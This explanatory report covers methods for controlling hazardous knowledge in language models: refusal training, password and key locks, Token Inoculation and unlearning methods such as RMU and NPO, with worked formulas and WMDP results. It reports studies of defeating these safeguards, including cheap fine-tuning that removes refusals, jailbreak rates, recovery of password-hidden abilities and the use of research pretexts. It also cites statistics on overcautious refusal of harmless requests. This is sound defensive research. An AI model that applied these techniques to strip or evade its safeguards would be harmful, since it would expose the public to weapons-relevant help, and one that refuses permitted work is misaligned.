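# Dangerous knowledge in AI models: locking it inside the weights, removing it, or serving it from outside

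## Where a model's knowledge sits and who might misuse it

Large language models learn to write, answer questions and produce code from very large collections of text. Those collections include virology papers and descriptions of software flaws, so a capable model acquires dual-use knowledge, which can serve both legitimate work and serious harm. Much of what a laboratory needs to know to make a vaccine would also help somebody make a biological weapon. A developer who wants to help the laboratory but not the weapon-maker can leave the knowledge in the model and control its use, remove it, or store it outside the model and supply it only to approved users. How well each option works depends on how the model acquired the knowledge and what the would-be misuser has access to.

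A harmless example can stand in for the dangerous ones. A biscuit company has a secret recipe with an unusual ingredient, black treacle. The recipe has leaked through an old staff memo that is now online and a former baker's post, and a developer's training text contains both. The company wants to stop the public from getting the recipe out of the model, but wants its own bakers to keep using the model to plan production.

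### How a model comes to hold a fact

A model is a neural network, made of many layers of simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths. These strengths are numbers called weights (or parameters), and a copy of them is all anyone needs to run the model. Training sets the weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers run examples through the network, and when the output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the connections to improve it. The first and longest stage, pretraining, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In this stage, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, from the text before it. Each time the memo appears in training, the adjustments make "treacle" a little more probable after the words that precede it. The recipe ends up stored as small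 changes to a great many weights, which the model also uses for other things.

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that the number of times a fact appears in the training text strongly predicts whether the model recalls it, so a recipe copied across hundreds of forums is a harder problem than one that appears in a single memo. In *LMEnt* (2025), researchers tested a one-billion-parameter model every 20,000 training steps and found that it gained and lost facts throughout training, with the largest share of gains in the last 20,000 steps. *The Future of Facts* (2026) summarises earlier research as placing factual associations in the MLP layers, the parts of the network that process each token separately. This identifies a general region but not where a particular fact is stored. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and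 colleagues, 2024) argues that deleting information from a model is unlike deleting a row from a database, because there is no way to cleanly identify one item among the parameters and remove it.

After pretraining comes post-training, which shapes how the model behaves. Developers show it examples of good answers, or reward some outputs and penalise others. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, and anyone who can change the weights can do it. It seems to be a poor way to teach a model new facts. Research reviewed in *The Future of Facts* found that models learn new facts slowly in fine-tuning, sometimes with more fabrication as a side effect, and that fine-tuning may mainly teach a model to bring out what it learned in pretraining. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier study by Jain and colleagues that calls the usual result a "wrapper"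 around capabilities that have hardly changed. If that is right, post-training that teaches a model to decline dangerous questions leaves the dangerous knowledge in the weights, and a little more fine-tuning can bring it out again.

### Where control can act

A hosted model runs on the developer's computers. Users send text through a web page or a programming interface (an API) and get text back, and the developer can screen both, keep logs and close accounts. Some hosts also sell fine-tuning, in which the host trains a private version of the model on examples the customer uploads, without handing over the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters the public can download. The developer need not release the training data. People who download the model run it on their own machines, where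 the developer can't monitor its use or recall it.

This leaves four places to intervene. The developer of the biscuit-aware model could remove the memo and the baker's posts from the data before training. The developer could also work on the weights, by training the model to decline, trying to remove the recipe afterwards, or confining it to a part of the model that someone can switch off. A third option is to keep the recipe in a document store and add it to the model's input only when a company baker asks. The fourth is to put checks on the server, such as an identity check or a classifier that blocks answers mentioning the recipe. Only the effects of changing the data or the weights carry over to a downloaded copy. Developers sometimes release a screening model alongside open weights, but as Tse and colleagues point out, anyone with the weights can trivially switch it off. It still prevents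 accidents and deters unsophisticated users.

### Suppression and removal

Suppression stops a model from showing knowledge that its weights still hold, while removal takes the knowledge out of the weights, so anyone who wants it back has to teach it to the model again. The two can look identical from outside, because a model that refuses to discuss the biscuit and a model that has no knowledge of it will both give answers that don't mention treacle.

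Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, give removal its strictest form. Let D be the training data and F the exact set of documents to forget. Train a fresh model on D without F. A method has unlearned F if the model it produces is statistically indistinguishable from that fresh one. Because training involves chance, the comparison is between distributions of possible models:

Dist(modified model, model retrained on D without F) ≤ τ

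Here Dist is some chosen measure of distance and τ is the tolerance. When τ is zero, the match must be exact, which is rarely attainable for a large model. Most researchers use "unlearning" far more loosely, to mean any change to a trained model's weights intended to remove chosen knowledge. Yoon and colleagues object that this groups together methods with quite different effects. Some make the forbidden answer less probable, some scramble the model's internal processing of the topic, and some overwrite one fact with another. All of them can pass a test that checks only whether the old answer has disappeared, but paraphrasing the question, asking in another language or doing a little extra fine-tuning has often brought the answer back.

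The strict definition also has a gap when the worry is a dangerous subject rather than a list of documents. Bogen and colleagues stress that even full retraining, which the field calls the "gold standard", guarantees nothing about outputs, because models generalise. A model trained without the memo and the posts may still infer the treacle from the packet's ingredient label and a thousand other ginger biscuit recipes. So a developer has to ask both whether the documents have left a trace and whether the model can still do the dangerous task without them. For misuse, the second question matters more.

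Suppression remains popular for practical reasons. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, true removal often means modifying every parameter, which scales badly and may damage the rest of the model. Suppression can act on the input, the internal activity or the output, wherever it takes the fewest resources.

### Four adversaries

What an attacker holds decides which safeguards are still in the way.

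| Adversary | What they hold | What still stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only user | An account on a hosted model | Everything: data, weights, document access, server checks |
| Fine-tuning customer | An account, plus the host's training service | The same, but the customer's examples can wear down safeguards in the weights |
| Weight holder | A copy of the weights, by download or theft | Gaps in the training data, and whatever protection in the weights survives tampering |
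| Output copier | A large number of the model's answers | Whatever keeps the knowledge out of those answers |

Users who can only prompt a model have the least access, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they can still sometimes get harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or breaking it into small steps. Customers who fine-tune a hosted model never see its weights but do change them, and Tse and colleagues note that this can override the model's safety training. The host can inspect the examples these customers upload, but nobody inspects what people do with a model when they hold the weights themselves.

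The output copier uses distillation, which means training a second model, the student, on the answers of the first, the teacher. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable students on as few as 1,000 examples from leading models. If the biscuit recipe never appears in the teacher's answers, the student has no obvious way to learn it. But if company bakers can get the recipe from the teacher and one of them is the copier, the copier can train the student on it.

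Tse and colleagues instead sort attackers by skill and resources, from ordinary users up to organisations with the means of a model developer. Their most useful observation is that a skilled team can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model once and post the result, after which an ordinary user only needs to download it. What ordinary users can do with an open-weight model therefore depends on the most skilled tamperer willing to share, so Tse and colleagues want developers to judge such a model by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it through fine-tuning.

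### Measuring what a model holds

Researchers cannot publish an exam on building weapons, so they test related knowledge instead. For *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) had specialists write four-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions cover knowledge that comes just before the hazardous material, is closely related to it or forms a component of it. In the biscuit case, they would cover how syrups keep a biscuit moist, not the recipe. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. The original paper counted 4,157 questions. The public set has 3,668, according to *Exploration Hacking* (2026), and *ICCU* (2026) gives the split as 1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry.

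Guessing scores 25%. A model that could answer a fifth of the questions and guessed on the rest would score 40%, with 20 points from the questions it could answer and a quarter of the remaining 80 from guessing. With 1,273 biology questions, luck moves a guesser's score by about a point in either direction, so 26% is consistent with guessing. A score far below 25% should raise suspicion, because consistently avoiding the right answer requires some information about which answer is right.

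However, a model can score above chance without knowing the material. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. They had trained their unfiltered models only until the models reached 50% on the same test, so the raw score left little room to tell knowledge from test-taking tricks. They therefore also used two other versions of the test. One has 868 questions and leaves out those that three other models could answer from the options alone. The other has 1,076 questions and scores each answer separately, so the model never sees the options side by side.

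A method that ruined the whole model would also lower its WMDP score to 25%, the level of chance, so researchers pair WMDP with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of roughly 14,000 questions across 57 subjects from law to medicine. Leading models score over 90% on MMLU. Researchers aim to bring the WMDP score near chance without changing the MMLU score. MMLU includes some biology, and the average can hide a small loss there, so O'Brien and colleagues report results for 53 subjects that exclude biology, and report school and college biology separately.

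Neither test separates suppression from removal. For that, researchers play the attacker: they fine-tune the altered model on the forbidden subject and count the tokens it takes to restore the old performance. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, did this with small models (254 million parameters) trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to forget. Each fine-tuning step used 260,000 biology tokens. A model treated with RMU, an unlearning method, was back at the ordinary model's level after 50 steps:

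50 × 260,000 = 13 million tokens

For a model trained without the articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment, undoing the filter took 350 steps, or about 92 million tokens, seven times as many as undoing RMU. The full training text held roughly 137 million biology tokens (3.7% of 3.7 billion). Undoing RMU therefore took about a tenth as many tokens as the original biology text, and undoing the filter took about two-thirds as many, which is close to learning the subject afresh.

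Such counts mean little unless we also know how much fine-tuning the attacks used. A safeguard that holds for half a million tokens may fail at 300 million, the most that O'Brien and colleagues tried, and their attack took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips. The fine-tuning text matters too. If the model recovers the recipe after fine-tuning on gardening articles, the recipe was in the weights all along. Recovering it after fine-tuning on the memo proves nothing, since anyone who has the memo already has the recipe.

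The compute ratio puts a model's remaining ability on a scale of training effort. Its raw material is the loss, a number for how badly a model predicts a text, where lower is better. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, train an ordinary baseline model on everything, record its loss on a subject as training goes on, and fit a curve. They then find the step at which the baseline had the same loss as the altered model and divide by the baseline's full training. Suppose the baseline trains for 10,000 steps and its loss on biscuit text after s steps is 30 ÷ s^0.25, which ends at 3.0. The altered model has a loss of 3.3. Solving for s:

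s = (30 ÷ 3.3)^4 ≈ 6,830, so the compute ratio is 6,830 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 0.68

A model with a loss only 10% higher performs like one that had about two-thirds of the training. At a loss of 3.6, that fraction would be 0.48.

In principle, a perfectly forgotten subject scores 0 and a fully retained one scores 1, but in practice scores cluster well above 0. In one of Roland and colleagues' experiments, on children's stories sorted by topic, a topic the model retained scored 0.99, while one that the developers had filtered out of the training data entirely still scored 0.65. The model had not been trained on any story labelled with that topic, but its training on other English stories still helped it predict much of the text. A removal method should therefore be compared with the filtered model's score rather than with 0. To detect knowledge that has been suppressed rather than removed, Roland and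 colleagues fine-tune the model on about half a million tokens of the forgotten subject and measure the ratio again.

Neither loss nor quiz scores directly measure how much practical help a model could give an attacker. Li and colleagues say that a model with a low score on their WMDP test probably lacks the knowledge to assist, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine its facts into the sequence of steps a weapon requires. Picking an answer from four options tests recognition, while writing out a recipe unprompted tests recall, which *The Future of Facts* shows emerging at a different point in training. O'Brien and colleagues list reasoning about images and using software tools among the abilities that WMDP leaves out. A low score can also mislead, because a model that fails the quiz may do well once someone pastes the relevant document into its input. Whatever the model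 can explain, its user still needs ingredients, equipment and practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that it remains difficult to assess how far such material barriers still hold people back from making biological and chemical weapons.

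## Refusal and conditional access trained into the weights

A developer who wants to keep the biscuit recipe from the public can train the model to refuse requests for it. This suppresses the recipe but leaves it in the weights. With conditional access, the model is trained to refuse by default and answer when a key or marker is present, so the company's bakers and the public can share the same weights.

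### Training a model to decline

The developer collects questions the model shouldn't answer and pairs each with a refusal. In the plainest version, the developer fine-tunes the model to predict the refusals. Another common version, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses two replies to each question, one preferred and one rejected. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *SudoLM*, set out its loss, which simplifies to:

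loss = −log σ(β × log(R ÷ A))

R is the factor by which training has multiplied the probability of the preferred reply, and A is the corresponding factor for the rejected one. β is a setting the developer chooses, and σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z). Before training, R and A are both 1, so the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose training makes "I can't share that" a hundred times more probable and "black treacle" a hundred times less probable. R ÷ A is then 10,000, and with β at 0.5 the loss falls to about 0.01. With so little loss left to reduce, further training barely changes the weights. The loss depends only on how probable the two replies are, so it can fall close to zero while the model still holds the whole recipe.

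Much of that change can happen in the first few words. A model writes one token at a time, and a reply that starts with "I can't" usually continues as a refusal. According to *SafeStart* (2026), earlier research found that safety training mostly changes the first tokens of a response. But a model that starts by refusing may still comply later in the reply. *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 article in the counter-terrorism journal CTC Sentinel, describes a pilot in which the organisation Tech Against Terrorism graded nearly 2,500 replies from 27 models to requests for help with terrorism. The models refused fully in 57% of cases. In another 15%, they objected and then supplied the content.

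In the same pilot, compliance rose from 17% to 42% when testers claimed to be doing research instead of planning harm but kept the technical content the same. Some people who make this claim are telling the truth, so a model that can't verify it must either accept it from everyone or refuse real researchers too.

Training a model harder against misuse tends to make it refuse more harmless requests. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained a model of 8 billion parameters on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals. On one test, the share of jailbreaks that worked fell from 11.5% to between 2% and 3%. But refusals of harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks rose from about a fifth to between 74% and 84%, and refusals of ordinary harmless requests rose from 4.5% to about a third. A control run indicated that the amount of training did not explain the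 increase, so the jailbreaks used in training seem to be the cause. The training included no harmless examples to balance the jailbreaks, so these results probably overstate the increase a careful developer would see.

### How little fine-tuning undoes it

An attacker who can fine-tune the model only has to undo its refusals, because the dangerous knowledge is already in the weights. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) was an early demonstration of how fragile refusal training is. It reported that even fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets weakened a model's safety training, though less than hostile data did, so a customer could damage the safeguard by accident.

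Early attacks were also cheap. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, then a large open-weight model, for under $200 of computing. *Guardrails Under Test* reports that the model then refused roughly 1% of harmful requests. It also reports that ten examples and a few dollars were enough to undo the safety training of a commercial model that customers could fine-tune but not download.

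Tampering can still defeat the safeguards in newer models. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters against nine kinds of tampering, with 40 trials for each pairing of model and attack. They scored replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, because a badly damaged model may comply with harmful requests without giving useful answers. For every model, at least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74, including for five versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had modified to make their safeguards harder to remove.

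Forty trials of each of nine attacks comes to 360 attempts per model, more than a casual attacker would make. The test is still fair for a published model, because one successful attack, once shared, is enough to defeat the defence. The number of attempts also helps explain why defences look better in the papers that propose them. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that developers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers found that the best resist several hundred.

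OpenAI obtained a similar result on a much larger model of its own, the open-weight gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the model further before its release, rewarding compliance. Refusals of unsafe prompts fell to nearly 0%, while scores on general benchmarks stayed about the same. The team had OpenAI's own training tools, so the result shows what a skilled group could do, rather than what a hobbyist could.

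On one of Wallace and colleagues' biology tests, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, so the score measured only its willingness to answer. After they removed the refusals and trained the model further on biology, it scored above the level of human experts. They attribute the gains from this training partly to the missing refusals and partly to new ability, so not all of the increase reflects knowledge the released model already had.

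### Passwords and secret keys

If a stated reason is too easy to fake, a developer could ask for something harder to fake, such as a password. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built models that work this way in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, but they did it to check whether safety testers would find abilities that had been deliberately hidden.

The training set has two halves. In one, each question appears without the password and is paired with a reply from a much weaker model. In the other, the password surrounds the question and the reply comes from a strong model. Fine-tuning on both halves produces a model that performs well with the password and badly without it. Asked about the biscuit with the password, it would answer "black treacle". Without the password, it would give the guess of a model that had not been trained on the memo, perhaps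 "golden syrup". Because a poor answer looks like ignorance, it doesn't reveal that there is something to hide, as a refusal would.

Greenblatt and colleagues then tried to recover the hidden abilities without the password. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, fine-tuning on a single good answer often restored most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples. Unlocking one subject usually unlocked others, even when each had its own password. Giving virology and chemistry separate passwords would therefore add little protection against someone able to fine-tune the model.

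The lock held up better in two cases. Demonstrations from a weak model recovered less of the locked ability, however many were used, and rewarding correct answers worked poorly when the locked model almost never produced one by chance. An attacker who wants help beyond their own expertise may lack good demonstrations to train on. The researchers also locked small models from the start of training, in case a lock added by fine-tuning was unusually shallow. Unlocking these models took two to four times as much data, but still only a small amount. None of these locks was built to resist tampering, so the results don't show how hard the best possible lock would be to remove.

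*SudoLM* uses the same idea to control access. Liu and colleagues divide a model's knowledge into public and privileged parts and generate a key of ten random tokens. They then use DPO to train the model to favor a detailed answer over a refusal when a privileged question comes with the key, and to favor the refusal when the key is missing. Approved users put the key in the system prompt, the block of instructions that comes before a user's question.

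With medicine as the privileged subject, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model answered or refused correctly 99.8% of the time. With the key, its medical answers scored 92.5 out of 100, compared with 91.8 for a model fine-tuned in the ordinary way on the same material. Its MMLU score fell from 65.2 to 63.9. However, the public questions in this test were unrelated to medicine, so the model only had to distinguish medicine from everything else. Dual-use subjects are harder because the harmless questions closely resemble the dangerous ones.

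In a second test, closer to that problem, the researchers taught the model facts about 200 invented authors and put the facts about 20 of them behind the key. The same model made the right choice 94.75% of the time, but a model that refused every question about the protected authors, with or without the key, would have scored 90.9%, because most of the questions concerned the other authors.

Liu and colleagues also tried thirty random wrong keys, ten at each of three lengths, and the model refused every time. They conclude that only an exact match works, but the test cannot establish this because random keys were unlikely to include a near miss, such as a key with nine of its ten tokens correct. An attacker has little reason to guess anyway. Llama 2, another model in the study, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which allows about 10^45 ten-token keys. It is far easier to get the key from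 an approved user who leaks or sells it. Everyone shares one fixed key, so the developer would then have to retrain the model to replace it.

### Token Inoculation

A host can avoid giving users keys by having its own server add the signal. Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, use this arrangement in a method they call Token Inoculation. Their method starts earlier than *SudoLM* does, while the model is still being trained on documents. They also test it on questions close to the hazardous ones.

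The first stage is continued pretraining, in which an already trained model goes back to predicting text. Lee and colleagues used 5,000 biology papers from a collection that accompanies WMDP, and 10,000 general documents. A program scored each sentence in the papers by whether its wording was closer to laboratory manipulation or to clinical medicine. It turned each sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how far that list pointed from the average clinical sentence towards the average laboratory one. The program put a special marker in front of sentences that scored above 0.15, which were 40.5% of the total. In the baker's post, "the dark colour comes from black treacle" would get a marker and "ginger biscuits keep for weeks in a tin" would not.

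In the second stage, the researchers fine-tuned the model on three sets of examples. The first has 2,000 multiple-choice questions drawn from the hazardous material, each with the marker and then the answer. The second has 500 of those questions without the marker, each paired with a refusal. The third has about 7,000 general examples to keep the model useful. In both stages, the researchers excluded the marker from the loss so that the model never learned to write it.

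When the public uses the model, the server leaves the marker out and the model refuses hazardous questions. If the server writes the marker at the start of the reply, where users cannot write, the model answers them. In a test of this set-up on Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters, the model scored 80.4% on the biology part of WMDP (WMDP-Bio) with the marker supplied, about the same as the original model's 79.2%. Without the marker, it refused 86.3% of the questions. When users typed the marker into their own questions, refusals rose slightly to 88.8%.

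The table gives the main comparison on Qwen2.5-14B, in percentages. RMU is an unlearning method that alters how the model internally processes a subject. MMLU here means an average over biology, virology and the subjects outside science and technology. In the last two columns, the model had to write its own answer without seeing any options.

| Training | WMDP-Bio correct | MMLU correct | Written WMDP-Bio replies with hazardous detail | Written virology questions refused |
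|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.2 | 79.7 | 45.0 | 0.0 |
| Token Inoculation | 17.9 | 74.2 | 6.9 | 30.1 |
| Plain refusal training | 1.9 | 47.9 | 3.5 | 48.2 |
| RMU | 22.9 | 72.7 | 13.8 | 0.0 |

The 17.9% accuracy is below chance because refusals count as wrong answers, not because the model has forgotten the subject. Plain refusal training, which used the same refusals and general examples but left out the marked answers, suppressed the hazardous material most thoroughly. However, it also lowered MMLU scores by 32 points, compared with 5.5 for Token Inoculation.

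To combine safety and usefulness in one number, Lee and colleagues define safety as the share of the original WMDP-Bio accuracy that has gone, and utility as the share of the original accuracy on MMLU's virology questions that remains. Virology is the harmless subject closest to the hazardous one, so it is where excessive refusals should show up first. Token Inoculation took virology from 53.6% to 48.2%:

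safety = 1 − 17.9 ÷ 79.2 ≈ 0.774

utility = 48.2 ÷ 53.6 ≈ 0.899

score = 2 × 0.774 × 0.899 ÷ (0.774 + 0.899) ≈ 0.83

The last line is the harmonic mean of safety and utility, which is low if either is low. A model that refused everything would score 0, because its safety would be 1 but its utility would be 0. RMU scored 0.69. Plain refusal training averaged 0.42 across three runs that varied widely (standard deviation 0.35), though an appendix to the same paper reports 0.64. Token Inoculation was ahead with either figure, but the size of its lead over plain refusal is uncertain.

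The harmonic mean also gives equal weight to losing a virology answer and leaking a hazardous one. A developer who worries far more about leaks could reasonably prefer plain refusal.

Token Inoculation scored highest on all five models tested, but its results were best on Qwen2.5-14B. WMDP-Bio accuracy ended between 17% and 30%. On Llama 3.1-8B, MMLU fell from 71.9 to 56.2, a much bigger drop than on the larger Qwen model.

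The early marking seems to matter. With fine-tuning alone, WMDP-Bio accuracy on Qwen2.5-14B fell no lower than 36.9%. Marking too many sentences restricted too much and lowered the virology score. The right threshold therefore depends on what a developer considers hazardous, and changing that definition means marking the text and training again.

When asked for written answers, Token Inoculation refused 87.9% of the hazardous questions, while RMU refused almost none and answered 91.2% of them incorrectly. Multiple-choice scores don't show this difference, which matters because an incorrect written answer can still contain correct quantities or procedures. Lee and colleagues had three language models judge every reply and flagged it if at least one found detail that could contribute to a biological hazard. They flagged 13.8% of RMU's replies and 6.9% of Token Inoculation's. On the 142 questions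 whose correct answers were the most hazardous, the figures were 38.7% and 8.5%.

These percentages are rough because they come from one training run per method and the judges did not see the correct answers, so a flagged reply could be specific but useless. *Guardrails Under Test* argues that confident nonsense gives an attacker no real help. Even so, the result is a good reason not to treat a low quiz score as proof that an unlearned model's replies are safe. Plain refusal had the lowest rate, 3.5%, because a model that refuses writes very little that anyone could use.

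### Whether knowledge makes refusal more precise

Lee and colleagues draw a broader conclusion from these results: a model refuses more precisely when it knows more about what it must refuse. If training contains only dangerous questions and refusals, the model can learn to decline anything that sounds similar, including harmless virology. When the researchers mapped the model's internal activity, 43% of the harmless virology questions fell inside the region that held 90% of the hazardous ones. To produce the dangerous answer under the marker, however, the model has to represent what that answer would be, and it can then refuse based on the answer instead of the topic. In the biscuit case, the model would decline to name the treacle but still explain why syrup keeps a biscuit soft.

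The refusals fit this account. Of 166 multiple-choice virology questions, the model with plain refusal training declined 97 and the Token Inoculation model 33. But the two models differed in their training data as well as in what they had learned, so the researchers ran a randomised test. They took one model that had finished continued pretraining and fine-tuned it 25 times, varying the share of marked questions that came with a correct answer from 30% to 100%. They measured how selective each run's refusals were:

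selectivity = 1 − (refusal rate on harmless questions ÷ refusal rate on hazardous questions)

A model that refuses both kinds equally often scores 0, and one that refuses only the hazardous kind scores 1. Token Inoculation refused 87.9% of hazardous questions, and its virology figure in the table is 30.1%, so it scores 1 − 30.1 ÷ 87.9, or about 0.66. Plain refusal, which declined 94.7% of the hazardous questions, scores about 0.49.

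The researchers dropped one run whose refusal rates fell outside their limits and compared the other 24. Runs that had kept more hazardous knowledge, measured with the marker present, tended to refuse more selectively. The rank correlation was 0.54, where 1 means the two orderings match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated.

This is decent evidence for a modest claim. The researchers assigned the share of correct answers at random, but the 0.54 correlation is between selectivity and the knowledge they measured after training. A run that trained well for some other reason could score high on both. In a second version with long written answers and 15 runs, selectivity had a correlation of 0.68 with measured knowledge and 0.52 with the assigned share. The 0.52 correlation also supports the claim, and it is better evidence of cause and effect because the share was assigned at random.

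The experiment also compares the effects of teaching correct and wrong answers. It doesn't test the effect of never having learned the subject, because every run began from a model that had already read the biology papers. At the lowest setting, fine-tuning then taught the model wrong answers to 1,400 of the 2,000 questions, which could make its refusals less precise in ways that never encountering the subject would not. All the runs used one model and one subject. The results therefore support putting correct answers behind the marker if a developer uses this method. Experiments on filtered training data are needed to test whether a model that never read the dangerous material can learn to refuse precisely.

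### When someone else holds the weights

Lee and colleagues assume that the model is hosted and that users see only its outputs, and they explicitly exclude anyone who holds the weights. A customer who fine-tunes the model through the host's training service also falls outside that assumption. Such customers were among the first to remove safety training from commercial models, so a host that relies on a marker would need to restrict or inspect their training data.

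When the same weights store the knowledge and control access to it, the marker is secure only while a server controls what goes into the model. People who run their own copy control the input themselves. They also don't need the marker or the password, since experiments on password-locked models recovered the hidden abilities without the password. A more secret key would not help, because the key is only a pattern in the input that changes the model's behaviour.

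Lee and colleagues suggest that an open-weight release would have to combine their method with defences that act on the weights. The five defended models in *TamperBench* are a discouraging precedent for such defences. Real encryption would instead make a copy of the weights unusable until someone with authority decrypted it. Tse and colleagues describe early proposals to encrypt a model's parameters and manage the keys on the chips that run it, but nobody has yet demonstrated them on a frontier model.

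## Unlearning after training

A developer who discovers after pretraining that the model knows the biscuit recipe could train a new model without the memo and the baker's posts. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) call this the best approach in principle, but often intractable because of the cost. Unlearning is meant to avoid that cost by fine-tuning the finished model instead. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) needed only 1,600 passages from biology papers, and up to 1,600 from Wikipedia, to lower an 8-billion-parameter model's WMDP-Bio score nearly to the level of random guessing.

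Most methods use two collections of text, a forget set and a retain set, and minimise a loss with a term for each:

loss = forget term + α × retain term

The retain term penalises damage to everything else, and α sets how much that damage counts. The methods differ mainly in the forget term.

### Gradient ascent and NPO

Ordinary training raises p, the probability the model gives to the correct next token. Gradient ascent lowers p on the forget set, using log p as the forget term in the loss. If the model gives "treacle" a probability of 0.5, log p is −0.7. At 0.05 it is −3.0, and at 0.005 it is −5.3. Each tenfold cut in p lowers the loss by another 2.3, and log p has no lower limit, so training keeps lowering p long after the model has stopped writing "treacle". The model uses the same weights for other tasks, so its other abilities are damaged too. Zhang and colleagues found that the model's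 general usefulness quickly dropped to zero and it began to write gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse. A retain term doesn't always prevent this. In Che and colleagues' tests, a model treated with gradient ascent plus a retain term scored 1.3 out of 10 for conversation, down from 7.8.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) is Zhang and colleagues' repair. They took the DPO loss used in refusal training and dropped the preferred reply, leaving only an answer to avoid:

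forget term = (2 ÷ β) × log(1 + A^β)

As in DPO, A is the factor by which training has changed the probability of the unwanted answer. NPO's push is 2A^β ÷ (1 + A^β) times as strong as gradient ascent's. At the start A is 1, so the two methods push equally hard. With β at 0.5, the ratio falls to 0.18 once "treacle" is a hundred times less probable, and to 0.02 once it is ten thousand times less probable. NPO therefore eases off where gradient ascent would go on doing damage. On TOFU, a test that uses biographies of 200 invented authors, Zhang and colleagues got reasonable results when forgetting half of the data, while earlier methods struggled with a tenth.

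Both forget terms depend only on how probable the answer is, so, like the DPO loss, they can be optimized without removing the recipe from the weights.

### RMU and circuit breaking

RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, works on the model's internal processing instead. As text passes through the network, each layer turns every token into a list of numbers, its representation, which the later layers use to predict what comes next. RMU fine-tunes the model so that, at one chosen layer, text about the forbidden subject produces a useless representation. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) sets out the standard target, a fixed random direction u multiplied by a number c. With the usual retain term, the loss is:

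loss = ‖h(forget text) − c × u‖² + α × ‖h(retain text) − h₀(retain text)‖²

Here h is the representation in the model under training, h₀ is the representation in an untouched copy, and ‖ ‖² is the squared distance between two lists of numbers. The first term moves the representations of all passages about the recipe towards the same arbitrary point, while the second keeps those of all other passages where they were. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) calls RMU one of the most widely used unlearning methods.

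*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reports that RMU lowered the WMDP-Bio accuracy of Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model, from 64.4% to 29.9%, while MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. The losses are mostly in subjects close to the unlearned ones. Li and colleagues, who introduced RMU alongside WMDP, tested an early version that used a direction computed from prompts about novices and experts instead of a random one. It largely preserved scores in college biology and computer science but greatly reduced them in introductory virology and computer security. They didn't try to unlearn chemistry, because they were unsure that the safety benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability.

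Circuit breaking extends RMU. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) found that a random target was unnecessary. Their preferred forget term is max(0, cos(h, h₀)), where h is the new representation and h₀ the old one. Training turns h away from h₀ until the two are at right angles, where the cosine is 0. They applied this term to the text of harmful replies, so that the model's processing breaks down as it starts to write one, whatever the prompt. Across a range of prompt attacks and attacks on internal activity, the average success rate against Llama 3 8B fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, with almost no loss in conversation scores.

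Fine-tuning removed that advantage. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) put a circuit-broken model through five fine-tuning attacks. Afterward, prompts for harmful content succeeded 84.8% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for the same model with ordinary refusal training.

### Telling removal from suppression

Relearning tests fine-tune an unlearned model to see whether the knowledge returns. They show little if the fine-tuning text contains the answers, because the model could have learned them from that text. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) avoids this problem by fine-tuning on some of the unlearned facts and testing on others. For example, a developer might unlearn ten of a company's secret recipes, each with an odd ingredient that the others give no hint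 of. The tester then fine-tunes the model on eight of them and asks about the other two. Any correct answers about those two must come from knowledge still in the weights.

Deeb and Roger mainly used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Their facts included the years of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions grouped into unrelated subjects, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. They tried RMU, gradient ascent with a retain term, and training on wrong answers, with each method set so that accuracy on other material fell by no more than 5%. They then retrained the model on 628 facts and tested it on another 157:

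recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy after retraining ÷ original model's accuracy after the same retraining

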